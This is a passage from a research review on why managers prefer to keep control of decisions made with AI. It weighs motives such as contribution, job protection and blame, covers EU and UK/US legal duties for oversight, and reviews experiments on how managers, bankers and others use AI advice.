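If managers feel the same way, they may most want approval over steps that others will see and nobody can undo, whatever the stakes. A manager might let AI analyze a large acquisition but insist on approving a routine letter to a customer. That would complicate the link between control and high-risk decisions, because many serious decisions are hard to reverse, but so are some minor ones. The study is too small to show this for managers, and only one of its tasks involved sending anything to another person.

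### Wanting a real part in the work

People may also keep a share of a decision because they want to contribute to it. Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human–AI collaboration* using a computer game. A person and an AI agent work as a team to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points, and neither gives the other orders. In the first experiment, 287 people recruited online played with different agents and said which they preferred.

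The researchers built five agents. One pursued the most valuable targets without regard to what the person was doing. Another left alone any target that the person was already chasing, and the remaining three added further restraint to this behavior:

- One stayed in the half of the playing area where the person was not.
- One slowed down to match the person's reaction time.
- One went for the least valuable targets and left the best ones to the person.

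People preferred the considerate agents to the one that maximized its own performance. Mayer and colleagues found evidence that players disliked unequal contributions, which suggests that they wanted an AI partner that left them a meaningful part. An agent that stays out of the person's way does not have to hurt the team's performance, because it wastes less effort on targets the person would have caught anyway, which can make up for the points it forgoes.

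The players had no veto and could not direct the agent, yet the division of the work affected which partner they liked, so they wanted something other than authority. A manager who only approves an AI's finished recommendations has full authority but may still feel that she contributes nothing. She might be happier with less formal power and a real part in the analysis. The worry about a less fulfilling life that Wheeler and colleagues found may reflect the same wish to contribute.

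A game differs greatly from a management meeting. People play games partly for pleasure, and a partner that takes all the good targets reduces that pleasure. Managers may also enjoy choosing a new colleague, but few can enjoy checking two hundred invoices. If a wish to contribute explains the preference, managers should be willing to give up dull decisions, including some with high stakes.

### Protecting jobs and status

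The experiments so far provide little evidence on whether managers hold on to decisions to protect their positions, because most participants had no position to protect. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* was an exception, with 2,000 American and British participants who each managed at least one person. The researchers call them gatekeepers because managers can slow down or stall AI projects that senior executives want. Some watched a video about AI displacing workers, and others watched a neutral video. About two in three of those who watched the displacement video were less willing to adopt AI or argue for it than the average manager who watched the neutral one.

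This is what one would expect from people who feel threatened, but other results fit job protection less well. The video that reduced managers' enthusiasm for AI also lowered their staffing plans, by about 0.2 standard deviations, whereas managers who wanted to protect their departments from machines would have resisted AI and defended the hiring. Enthusiasm for AI fell most among those who had expected to hire more people over the next year, and the researchers suggest that managers were trying to keep things as they were.

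After watching the video, managers expected less benefit from AI and worried more about its risks, and these two changes explained the fall in their enthusiasm about equally. So the video may have lowered enthusiasm by making AI look like a worse idea for the firm, without making any manager fear for her own job. It discussed the effects on workers in general and did not mention managers' authority.

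Managers who already had more decision authority were more willing to adopt and promote AI. If people resist AI to protect their power, those with the most power might be expected to resist it most. But the researchers did not assign authority at random, and managers who have it can usually decide how their teams use AI, so they may welcome AI because they expect to stay in charge of it.

Managers can also use control to pursue aims their company does not share. Irlenbusch cites research by Kim and coauthors in which managers overrode an algorithm's recommendations because of prior beliefs or conflicts of interest, which reduced the gains from its predictions. A manager who wants to hire a friend has a reason to keep the final say that is unrelated to the AI's accuracy, the pleasure of deciding or the safety of his job, and he is unlikely to mention that reason in a survey.

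Founders are a useful comparison, because they are less likely than employed managers to lose their jobs to an AI system that they introduce themselves. In a Harvard Business School working paper from June 2026, researchers asked 199 founders of North American technology startups how likely they were to delegate customer service in each of three ways. The average was 74.2 percent for a person working with AI, 42.2 percent for a person alone and 39.3 percent for AI alone. (Founders rated each option separately, so the figures do not add up to 100.)

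Fear for their own jobs can hardly explain why founders preferred the combination so strongly. A wish to make the decisions personally can't explain it either, since all three options gave the work to someone or something else. The founders seem to have wanted a person involved, whoever it was. But they were unusually enthusiastic users of AI, and two-thirds of their companies sold something with a generative AI component. Customer service decisions also seldom threaten a firm's survival.

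The founders also read either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI handles customer service. Compared with the pessimistic version, the optimistic one raised their estimates of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4. Beliefs about performance therefore matter. If the information worked only by changing those beliefs, each extra point of expected performance raised willingness to delegate by about 0.8 points. But founders with similar beliefs about AI's ability still differed widely in how much they would delegate. A wish for control may explain some of that variation, but so could worry about losing customers or about who would be held responsible for a mistake.

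A more direct way to test whether managers are protecting their jobs would be to guarantee some of them their position and pay for several years, then ask how much weight an AI should have in a decision. If they gave it more weight than managers without the guarantee did, job protection would explain at least part of the preference. A similar experiment could test whether status matters by telling some managers that their colleagues would never learn how much of the decision the AI had made.

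## Whether responsibility and blame explain the preference

Managers who expect to be blamed even if the AI decides have a reason to keep the decision themselves, while managers who could blame the AI have a reason to hand it over. Responsibility can explain why managers want human-dominant collaboration only if the reason to keep the decision is usually stronger.

### When a better AI is worse for the manager

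In the earlier example, where a success earned the company 10 and a failure cost it 10, a human with a 60 percent success rate averaged 2 and an AI with 70 percent averaged 4. Suppose the manager's bonus and prospects give her a tenth of whatever the company gains or loses, and that she takes blame worth 1 unit whenever her own decision fails. If she decides, her average result is 0.1 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2. If the AI decides and each of its failures brings her B units of blame, her average is 0.1 × 4 − 0.3 × B, so delegating is better for her only if B is less than 2.

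A manager can therefore rationally refuse an AI that is better for the company if she expects more than twice as much blame for its failures as for her own. This expectation is plausible, since colleagues may put a bad hire down to bad luck if she made it after three interviews, but to neglect of her job if she left the choice to a machine.

Blame can also make the manager accept an AI that is worse for the company. If the AI succeeds only 55 percent of the time, the company's average result falls to 1, and her own average result from delegating is 0.1 × 1 − 0.45 × B. She still does better by delegating if B is less than about 0.67, that is, if pointing to the AI spares her more than a third of the blame.

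The same calculation suggests why managers might keep high-risk decisions in particular. If her share of the results and the blame both grow in proportion to the stakes, the limit on B stays at twice the blame for her own failure. But bonuses often have a ceiling, while a failure that ruins the company can end a career. Suppose the blame for her own failure rises to 10 units while her share of the company's result stays at 0.2 if she decides and 0.4 if the AI does. If she decides, her average is 0.2 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.8, so the AI is better for her only if B is below 14, or 1.4 times the blame for her own failure. A manager who expects 1.5 times as much blame for an AI's failures would therefore delegate the small decision and keep the large one, even though the AI is equally good at both.

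The example shows how to distinguish this motive from the wish for control. If the company credibly promised to judge her no more harshly for the AI's failures than for her own, B would fall to the level of blame she faces for her own failures. She would then delegate both decisions, while a manager who simply likes to decide would have no reason to change her mind.

### How others judge people who delegate

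The size of B depends on how other people assign blame, and research findings on this are mixed. Hüholt and Szech review the research in their paper on delegating moral decisions. In experiments on delegation between humans, including work by Bartling and Fischbacher, third parties punished people less for selfish decisions that they had delegated. Argenton and coauthors found that delegating also reduced the reward people received for generous decisions. A manager who expects the same treatment has an incentive to delegate unpopular decisions and make popular ones herself.

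Gogoll and Uhl found that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a human. However, *Hiding Behind Machines*, the experiment on delegated puzzle answers, found that people received less punishment for a bad outcome if they had delegated to a machine. These findings are compatible if observers dislike the choice of a machine but hold the person who chose it less responsible once something has gone wrong. A manager would then have a reason to avoid the AI if her boss watches how she works, but a reason to use it if her boss notices only bad outcomes.

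Both findings compare a machine with a human delegate, so they don't show how much blame a manager would have received for deciding herself. They also leave out the manager who gets advice from AI and makes the final decision. People may accuse her of trusting a machine too easily if she follows bad advice, or of ignoring a warning if she overrules good advice. A written record of the AI's recommendation makes the second accusation easy to prove. If that accusation does more damage than the first, a manager with the final say would have a reason never to overrule the AI.

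A manager may also misjudge how others will divide the blame for a shared decision. Dong and Bocian found that when a human and an AI make a decision together, people hold the AI more responsible for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's. A manager who gives AI 30 percent of the weight in a decision to dismiss an employee may feel that it carries part of the responsibility, while her colleagues see the decision as hers. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between teams of humans and teams of a human and an AI, which suggests that sharing a decision with an AI may spread the blame no more than sharing it with a colleague.

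*Blame the Machine?* describes earlier research that gives managers further reason for caution. People saw personnel decisions as less fair when an algorithm made them, whether they were promotions or layoffs. In other studies, people affected by a decision blamed whoever carried it out and delivered it. When an AI system selects employees for dismissal, a manager usually has to tell them, so she might get the blame even if she had no part in the choice.

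### Promotions and dismissals

*Blame the Machine?* tested whether people hand unpleasant decisions to an algorithm. Its 288 participants, mainly graduate students and young professionals with an average age of 28, imagined being the chief information officer of a large company. They had to predict how well ten software engineers would do as consultants, using eight pieces of information about each. Depending on the version, the company would either promote engineers who scored above an unknown threshold or dismiss those who scored below one.

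Before starting, participants chose whether to make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm that used the same information. Just under half first watched the algorithm make ten practice predictions and saw how far off each one was. More accurate predictions gave participants a better chance of winning a gift voucher.

| Share who used the algorithm | Without practice rounds | After practice rounds |
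|---|---|---|
| Promotions | 29% (22 of 77) | 10% (6 of 59) |
| Dismissals | 31% (25 of 81) | 18% (13 of 71) |

Overall, 25 percent of participants left the dismissals to the algorithm and 21 percent left the promotions to it. Blame avoidance predicts a difference in this direction, but chance could easily produce one this size (p = 0.37). Allowing for sampling error, the true difference could be anywhere from 5 points in the opposite direction to 14 points in the predicted one. Watching the algorithm make mistakes had a much clearer effect, cutting its use from 30 to 15 percent. The paper concludes that aversion to algorithms outweighs the wish to avoid blame.

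The low overall use of the algorithm supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. More than three-quarters of participants made the predictions themselves instead of delegating them to the algorithm, so few can have been looking for a machine to take the blame. But on a scale from 1 to 100, the algorithm was off by an average of 20.0 points and the participants by 20.7. People who kept the task therefore gave up little accuracy, and under the strict definition they showed no algorithm aversion, since nobody had told them that the algorithm was better. They may have liked making the predictions. Participants also could not delegate to another person, so the experiment cannot distinguish a dislike of algorithms from a reluctance to delegate to anyone.

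The design was a fairly weak test of blame avoidance. The engineers were fictional, and participants faced no boss, colleague or dismissed employee who could blame them. They could feel bad about imagining a dismissal, but they had no reputation to protect. Even a clear gap between the two versions would have been hard to interpret, because the paper suggests that people may keep promotion decisions for themselves because they enjoy giving good news. That would raise the algorithm's relative share of dismissals even if no one were trying to avoid blame.

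The answers suggest that people may use an algorithm to avoid blame for an unpleasant decision only if they think it is competent, since relying on a bad algorithm would be a poor excuse. Among participants who had more confidence in the algorithm than in human forecasts, 68 percent let it handle dismissals and 48 percent promotions if they had not watched it practice, compared with 47 and 23 percent if they had. Those who had more confidence in human forecasts used the algorithm at most about 18 percent of the time for either task. However, the groups were small, and participants rated their confidence after making their choice, so some may have adjusted the rating to match.

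Hüholt and Szech describe another layoff study, in which Freisinger and Schneider found that people deciding about a fictional layoff on their own behalf were more inclined to delegate to AI than people acting for someone else. In interviews, participants mainly explained delegation as a way to relieve themselves of responsibility. People affected by the decision leaned toward human decision-makers when those deciding acted on their own behalf. Managers nearly always act for someone else, whether a superior, the board or the owners, and may feel they have no right to pass on a duty others gave them.

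### A moral choice with real consequences

Hüholt and Szech gave participants a decision that affected real people. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough to buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. The researchers carried out the decision for about one participant in ten. Participants could make the decision themselves or delegate it, and those who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

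Half the participants could delegate to an AI and half to another participant, whose choice would then count for both. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17 percent of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75 percent of those who could delegate to a person. In the second, with more than 4,800 Germans and Americans, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 percent.

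These results conflict less with *Blame the Machine?* than they first appear to, because most people in all three experiments kept the decision themselves. In *Blame the Machine?*, 23 percent of participants handed their task to a machine, which is between the two figures for AI here.

The second experiment tested whether responsibility affected the choice. Half the participants were told that the donation was hypothetical, so they would not have to choose a charity even if they said they would decide themselves.

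| Share who delegated | Hypothetical donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| To an AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| To another participant | 20.7% | 15.9% |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to a person, so responsibility had opposite effects within the same experiment. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people find it hard to justify passing a moral choice to a stranger who is no better qualified than they are. People can tell themselves that an AI will choose better because it is a different kind of decision-maker.

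The evidence for this self-justification comes from participants' ratings of how well AI makes moral decisions. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the real donation probably caused the higher rating. This small effect matters for the trust explanation because it means that wanting to be rid of a decision can raise trust in the AI, which a survey would then record as the reason for delegating.

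In the first experiment, 19 percent of those who delegated to the AI said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44 percent of those who delegated to a person. But far more people delegated to the AI, so in both cases about 3 percent of all participants gave this reason. The reported wish to hand over responsibility therefore explains almost none of the AI's greater appeal. Expecting a better decision explains most of it, since about 7.5 percent of all participants gave that reason for choosing the AI and well under 1 percent gave it for choosing a person. Hüholt and Szech would reply that this belief in the AI is partly an excuse. The higher ratings support them, though a shift of 0.18 points on a five-point scale seems too small to account for the whole difference.

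In the second experiment, people who delegated also felt less responsible, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The difference was about a quarter of a point larger when they delegated to the AI. The researchers note that they cannot tell whether delegating made people feel less responsible or people who already felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

Participants could escape only guilt and perhaps the effort of choosing. No one would hold them to account, and they would not find out what happened. A manager who delegates a dismissal to AI will usually see the result, and so will everyone else in the office. The experiment is therefore better evidence about private feelings of responsibility than about blame, and it may overstate how attractive AI is to people who expect to be questioned about the decision afterward.

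In the second experiment, 41 percent of people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 percent of those who found it very easy. This would count against the idea that managers will always keep difficult decisions for themselves. People may most want someone or something else to decide when the choice is hard. But difficulty differs from stakes, and a manager can find a decision with serious consequences quite easy.

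### When managers have to justify themselves

Public managers answer to the law as well as to their superiors, which makes them a good group for studying responsibility. In *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, 538 managers each made four hiring judgments and gave equal weight to AI and human advice. Some were reminded that discrimination in hiring is unlawful, and they may have given the AI's advice more weight than the human's.

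If the thought of legal trouble made managers prefer human judgment, the reminder should have had the opposite effect. It drew attention to discrimination, and managers may have thought AI was less likely to discriminate. They may also have thought that a decision in line with the AI's advice would be easier to defend in court. The experiment doesn't separate the wish to avoid discrimination from the wish to avoid blame for it. The result is also tentative, and it concerns a choice between two advisers rather than who makes the final decision.

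Managers in business seem to expect that mentioning AI will do little to protect them from blame. *How Managers Make Sense of AI Versus Human Advice* (Kohl, 2026), a master's thesis, draws on interviews with eleven managers. They used AI to organize their thinking, produce options and speed up early analysis, but saw the final decision as their own responsibility. When they had to explain a decision to others, especially a visible one, they turned the AI's output into reasons of their own. Managers who thought "the AI recommended it" was a good excuse would want people to know about the recommendation, but these managers apparently expected it to weaken their case.

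Managers' habit of presenting AI analysis as their own reasoning also makes the preference harder to interpret. A manager who does this looks fully in charge and may describe herself that way in a survey, even when most of the analysis came from AI. Interviews have the same weakness, because few managers would tell a researcher that they let a machine take responsibility. Kohl's thesis had only eleven participants, so it can suggest how the need for justification works but not how common it is.

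### What the law requires

A manager can feel responsible for a decision without having a legal duty to make it, and she may not know what duties the law does impose. The starting point for European law on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

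In the hiring example, where an AI system cut two hundred applications to ten, the other 190 applicants may have received a wholly automated rejection. Having a person sign the rejections would not necessarily change that. In its 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. So the GDPR can require that a person have real influence over the decision, though it doesn't specify how much as a percentage. The EU is now revising the regulation. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed on their position but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

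The EU AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include software that sorts CVs and tools for managing workers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* says that overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much.

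Article 14 does not specify how much weight human judgment must have in a decision, and it does not generally require a person to approve each result. But for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before a company acts on it. Lawmakers did not set a similar requirement for hiring.

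According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using one at work. People also have a right to know when a company uses one of the listed systems to make, or help make, decisions about them.

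As of December 2026, neither article's duties for these systems apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm note, says an amendment moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another firm's summary, shows that the delay covers the sections containing both articles. For AI built into regulated products, the rules start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

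Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, company directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence, whether or not they use AI. A board that approved a takeover only because an AI recommended it would have trouble showing independent judgment. But ignoring a warning from a reliable AI could make it hard to show reasonable care, so these duties do not always favor relying less on AI.

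Delaware law, under which many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully selected experts. The statute refers to people, so a director who relies on an analyst's report that used AI is closer to the situation it describes than one who relies on the AI's output directly. That gives boards a legal reason to get AI-based advice through a person, even if the person doesn't make the advice more accurate.

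### How much of the preference is compliance

The EU AI Act could not have been a legal reason for the 70/30 result. It was only a proposal when Haesevoets and colleagues published their research in 2021, and its oversight duties for hiring systems will not apply for another year. The GDPR was already in force and could have made some managers wary of letting AI decide alone. If managers had European rules in mind when they answered, the GDPR might help explain why so few wanted AI to have more weight than humans.

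The law also requires something different from what the managers said they wanted. Under a fixed 70/30 formula with no exceptions, nobody could reverse a result that went against the manager. Letting AI rank every applicant and a trained manager reject the ranking seems closer to what Article 14 requires, even if she rarely rejects it. Managers concerned mainly with compliance would therefore be likely to insist on a veto and care much less about their percentage. The 30 percent who wanted full human control went well beyond what either law requires.

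The legal rules also do not depend on how much the company could lose. Using AI to sort applications for a junior post is high-risk under the EU AI Act because it affects people's access to work. Using it to assess an acquisition that could bankrupt the buyer is not high-risk under the Act merely because of the money involved, and Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals rather than shareholders. If compliance were the main motive, managers would keep tighter control over small personnel decisions than over enormous investments. Directors have legal duties that cover those investments, but most managers are not directors.

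People also keep decisions for themselves when no law gives them a reason to, as did most participants who chose between charities and most who predicted the engineers' performance. Compliance can set a minimum for human involvement in some decisions, and it gives managers a respectable reason for a preference they may hold anyway. Researchers could test how much compliance adds to that preference by telling some managers that lawyers had approved every proposed split between human and AI, then checking whether those managers gave AI more weight than others did.

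The EU AI Act could strengthen the responsibility motive once its duties apply. If a company assigns a particular manager to oversee a hiring system, it is easier to say afterward who should have stopped a bad decision. The company will also have to tell applicants that the system played a part, so the manager could no longer present its advice as entirely her own reasoning. She may respond by checking the AI more carefully or by following it more closely, depending on whether she expects people to be more forgiving if she wrongly rejects its advice or wrongly accepts it.

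## What managers do with AI advice, and whether human control improves decisions

A manager who asks for 70 percent of the weight in a decision may still adopt the AI's recommendation once she sees it, or she may use her larger share and make the decision worse. Surveys can't show either outcome, so researchers have to observe how people use AI advice and check how their decisions turn out.

### A preference that did not carry over into behavior

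Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, compared what people said they wanted with what they did. They recruited 216 participants online in the United Kingdom to judge whether a patient had cardiovascular disease or whether the home team had won a soccer match. Participants used 12 facts about each case, along with advice from a machine-learning model based on six of them. About half the participants first chose how those six facts would be selected. They picked experts and an algorithm together 48 percent of the time, experts alone 32 percent and an algorithm alone 20 percent. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of these methods.

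The six facts and the advice were actually the same in every version. People followed the advice about equally often no matter who they thought had selected the facts, and letting them choose the method made no clear difference either. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Based on a rough conversion of the reported figures, people may have followed the advice up to 11 percentage points less often when they thought an algorithm had selected the facts than when they thought experts had.

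This result shows that people can want human involvement in an AI system and then ignore that involvement when they use the system. It doesn't show that managers who ask for 70 percent of a decision will use less than that, because these participants were not managers, their preference was about who helped to build the model, and they always had the final say.

Participants saw the advice only when it contradicted their first answer, which makes it easy to see how well they used it.

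| When the advice contradicted the first answer | Heart disease | Soccer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | 47% | 31% |
| Advice was right | 53% | 69% |
| Participant switched to the advice | 54% | 38% |
| Final answer was right | 50% | 46% |

They followed the advice less often for soccer than for heart disease, although the soccer advice was much more likely to be right. Within each task, they also seem to have been unable to tell which advice to reject. If they had switched answers at random, as often as they actually did, their final answers would have been right 50 percent of the time for heart disease and 45 percent for soccer, almost exactly what they achieved. Across all cases, the advice raised their accuracy from about 55 to 58 percent, while the model alone scored about 62 percent.

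The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the model was or whether their own answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn. Managers are often in a similar position. A company rarely finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

### Executives with an AI adviser

*Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes* (Keding and Meissner, 2021) reports an experiment in which 150 senior executives considered a hypothetical investment in research and development. The executives trusted advice from AI more than advice from people. AI advice also affected their choices and made them think more highly of the decision, partly because the process seemed more structured.

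This is consistent with the 70/30 result, because an executive can prefer an AI adviser to a human one and still want her own judgment to count for more than either. Keding and Meissner call the behavior overreliance. By a stricter definition, people over-rely on AI only if they follow wrong advice when their own judgment would have been better. The investment in the study was imaginary, so it had no outcome that could show this.

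In a later experiment described in Harvard Business Review (2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, then either discussed it with peers or consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. But everyone forecast the same share, and if its price had risen more, the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate than the cautious ones. The rise in confidence is therefore more likely to hold for other decisions than the loss of accuracy.

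Confidence also rose in *Beyond Black Boxes*, an experiment in which 976 managers worked on a business strategy without AI, with GPT-4o (a general model from 2024), or with a system of three AI agents built to guide them through the reasoning. Experts rated the work done with GPT-4o as modestly better, but the specialized system did not improve quality on average. Experienced managers did better with the specialized system without becoming overconfident, whereas highly educated participants became more confident without doing better. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, a 2026 experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, studied 348 people working under time limits. Using a language model did not improve their foresight either. It made their thinking about strategy broader but shallower and gave them more information than they could handle.

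Managers' greater certainty after consulting AI therefore isn't evidence that their decision has improved. That certainty could also make them less likely to ask anyone else.

### Who is supposed to have written the draft

Much of managers' work with AI is checking drafts. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and analyzed an experiment with 813 of them. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. Everyone in the same field reviewed the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

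Across all 813 managers, the supposed author had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The researchers did find differences among managers whose companies already list AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart. In the survey, 23 percent of managers said their companies do this.

| Managers at companies with AI agents on the chart | Draft from an AI tool | Change if from an "AI employee" |
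|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (0–100) | 44 | −7 |
| Asked for a further review that could cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their corrections that were justified. It fell from 44 to 37, or about 16 percent. The same managers showed no such drop when they thought a human employee had written the documents, so the word "employee" alone can't explain the decline.

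Some of the extra requests for review may have been sensible, because managers who requested one earned a bonus if they had caught fewer than half the errors and paid a penalty if they had caught most of them. But Emma Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that these managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road." A company that relies on such requests needs another reviewer who does check.

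If managers keep control of decisions because they expect to answer for them, anything that makes the AI seem responsible should weaken their reason to check its work. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a company with an AI agent named Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. Yet between Kevin and the manager who approved its work, only the manager can be disciplined or lose a job over the mistake.

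This evidence comes from a preliminary draft, and the group that reacted was small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers worked at such companies, the group had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each supposed author. These companies are also more often large and in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, industry or managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern, but something they did not measure might. Some accounts omit that most managers in the experiment showed no clear effect. For example, the Boston Consulting Group's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) says that managers found 18 percent fewer errors, without this qualification.

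### How a final say can lose its influence

All the managers in this experiment had to approve the documents themselves, so they kept formal authority, the right to approve a decision. But some may have lost real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to belong to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. Wiles and colleagues take this distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole.

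Suppose a purchasing director must choose among 40 suppliers. An AI system removes 15 that cannot deliver within 30 days, ranks the other 25, summarizes the top three and preselects the first. The director can still choose any of the 40. But one of the removed suppliers might deliver in 35 days at half the price, and the company could easily wait the extra five days. The director is unlikely to reconsider that supplier if she doesn't know the system removed it.

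The preselected option has a different effect, because the manager can see the alternatives but has to work to choose one. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that two hours of research would turn up a supplier who saves the company €10,000. The expected saving is €1,000, far more than two hours of her time is worth. But the company would get the saving, while she would have to explain the delay, so she may approve the preselected supplier even if she is neither lazy nor especially trusting of AI.

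The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by a technology executive, warns that this kind of deference becomes routine when deadlines are close and challenging the system takes extra work. The article gives no data on how often that happens. It recommends that companies record what an AI system ranked, filtered and set as the default, and who approved the result.

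Approval records alone can't show who is deciding. Two managers might each approve the AI's recommendation in 97 of 100 cases. One would have chosen the same option without it in all 97, while the other would have chosen differently in 30 cases but gave way in 27 of them. The company could tell them apart by asking both to record a choice in some cases before they see the recommendation. It would also have to show them some of the options that the system normally removes.

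The director would have more real authority if she had set the 30-day limit herself and could change it. A manager can therefore shape many decisions by setting such limits, even without reviewing each case, whereas a manager who reviews every case may still have little influence on the outcomes.

### Bankers with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested how giving a person the final say affects the quality of AI advice. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank advised on whether to invest in personal loans. Each judged ten loans alone, then judged them again after seeing the AI's assessment of the risk. The AI, a prediction model trained on about a million past loans, was right about 73 percent of the time on loans outside its training data.

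Seeing the AI's assessment moved the bankers' recommendations closer to it, but 30 percent of their final recommendations still differed. The bankers were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. With so few bankers, though, the reported figures are compatible with a loss in accuracy of up to about 8 points or a gain of up to about 2.

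For a yes-or-no decision, one of the two must be right whenever a person and an AI disagree. The effect of letting the person overrule the AI is therefore

change in accuracy = share overruled × (2 × share of those that the person gets right − 1).

The bankers departed from the AI in 30 percent of cases and lost 3 points, so they must have been right in about 45 percent of those cases (0.30 × (2 × 0.45 − 1) = −0.03). When a banker and the AI disagreed, picking one of their recommendations at random would have done about as well as following the banker.

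In the second part of the study, bank customers each considered ten loans, with €100 to invest in each and a chance of being paid according to the outcome of one decision. They decided once alone and once after receiving advice. Yang and colleagues analyzed the decisions of 130 customers, who believed that their advice came from an AI, from a banker working with AI, or from a banker. (The last two groups got the same advice, but the researchers did not tell the last group about the AI.)

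Customers followed advice from a banker working with AI 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from AI alone. The gap was 21 points for riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9 points for safer ones. Part of the gap might have come from the advice itself, which differed for six of the ten loans. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79 percent of the time when a banker was involved and 68 percent of the time when one wasn't.

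Customers who thought a banker had worked alone followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI. They seem to have valued the banker's presence more than the combined expertise of banker and AI. A follow-up online experiment with 100 people suggested that people followed the advice more because of emotional trust. There was no sign that they did so because they thought the advice was more accurate.

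Customers who got advice from a banker working with AI also earned more, by an estimated 45 percent. The figure depends on a statistical method that gives great weight to investments that returned very little. These customers gained because the advice was good; seven of the ten recommendations were right, whichever source they came from. The banker's involvement would probably have made bad advice more persuasive too.

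In one respect, the experiment makes human advice look better than it would be in practice. To give all customers the same advice, the researchers used the bankers' most common answer for each loan but told customers that it came from one banker. An actual customer would get a single banker's opinion, including any mistakes that banker made.

### When people with AI beat the better of the two

Evidence from one bank cannot show whether giving humans the final say usually improves decisions. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 percent of the systems covered, a person made the final decision after receiving AI input, so the results mostly concern decisions under human control.

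They compared each combination of people and AI with people working alone, and with whichever of the two did better alone. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The update covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and draws on almost entirely different studies. Both papers give their results in standard deviations.

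| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Based on the 2026 figures, and assuming performance follows a bell curve, the average result of people working with AI falls at about the 70th percentile of people working alone, but at about the 36th percentile of whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. A manager who asks whether AI improves her decisions will usually find that it does, and may never ask whether the AI would have done better without her.

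In the 2024 analysis, the effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI's help 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI's help 90 percent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

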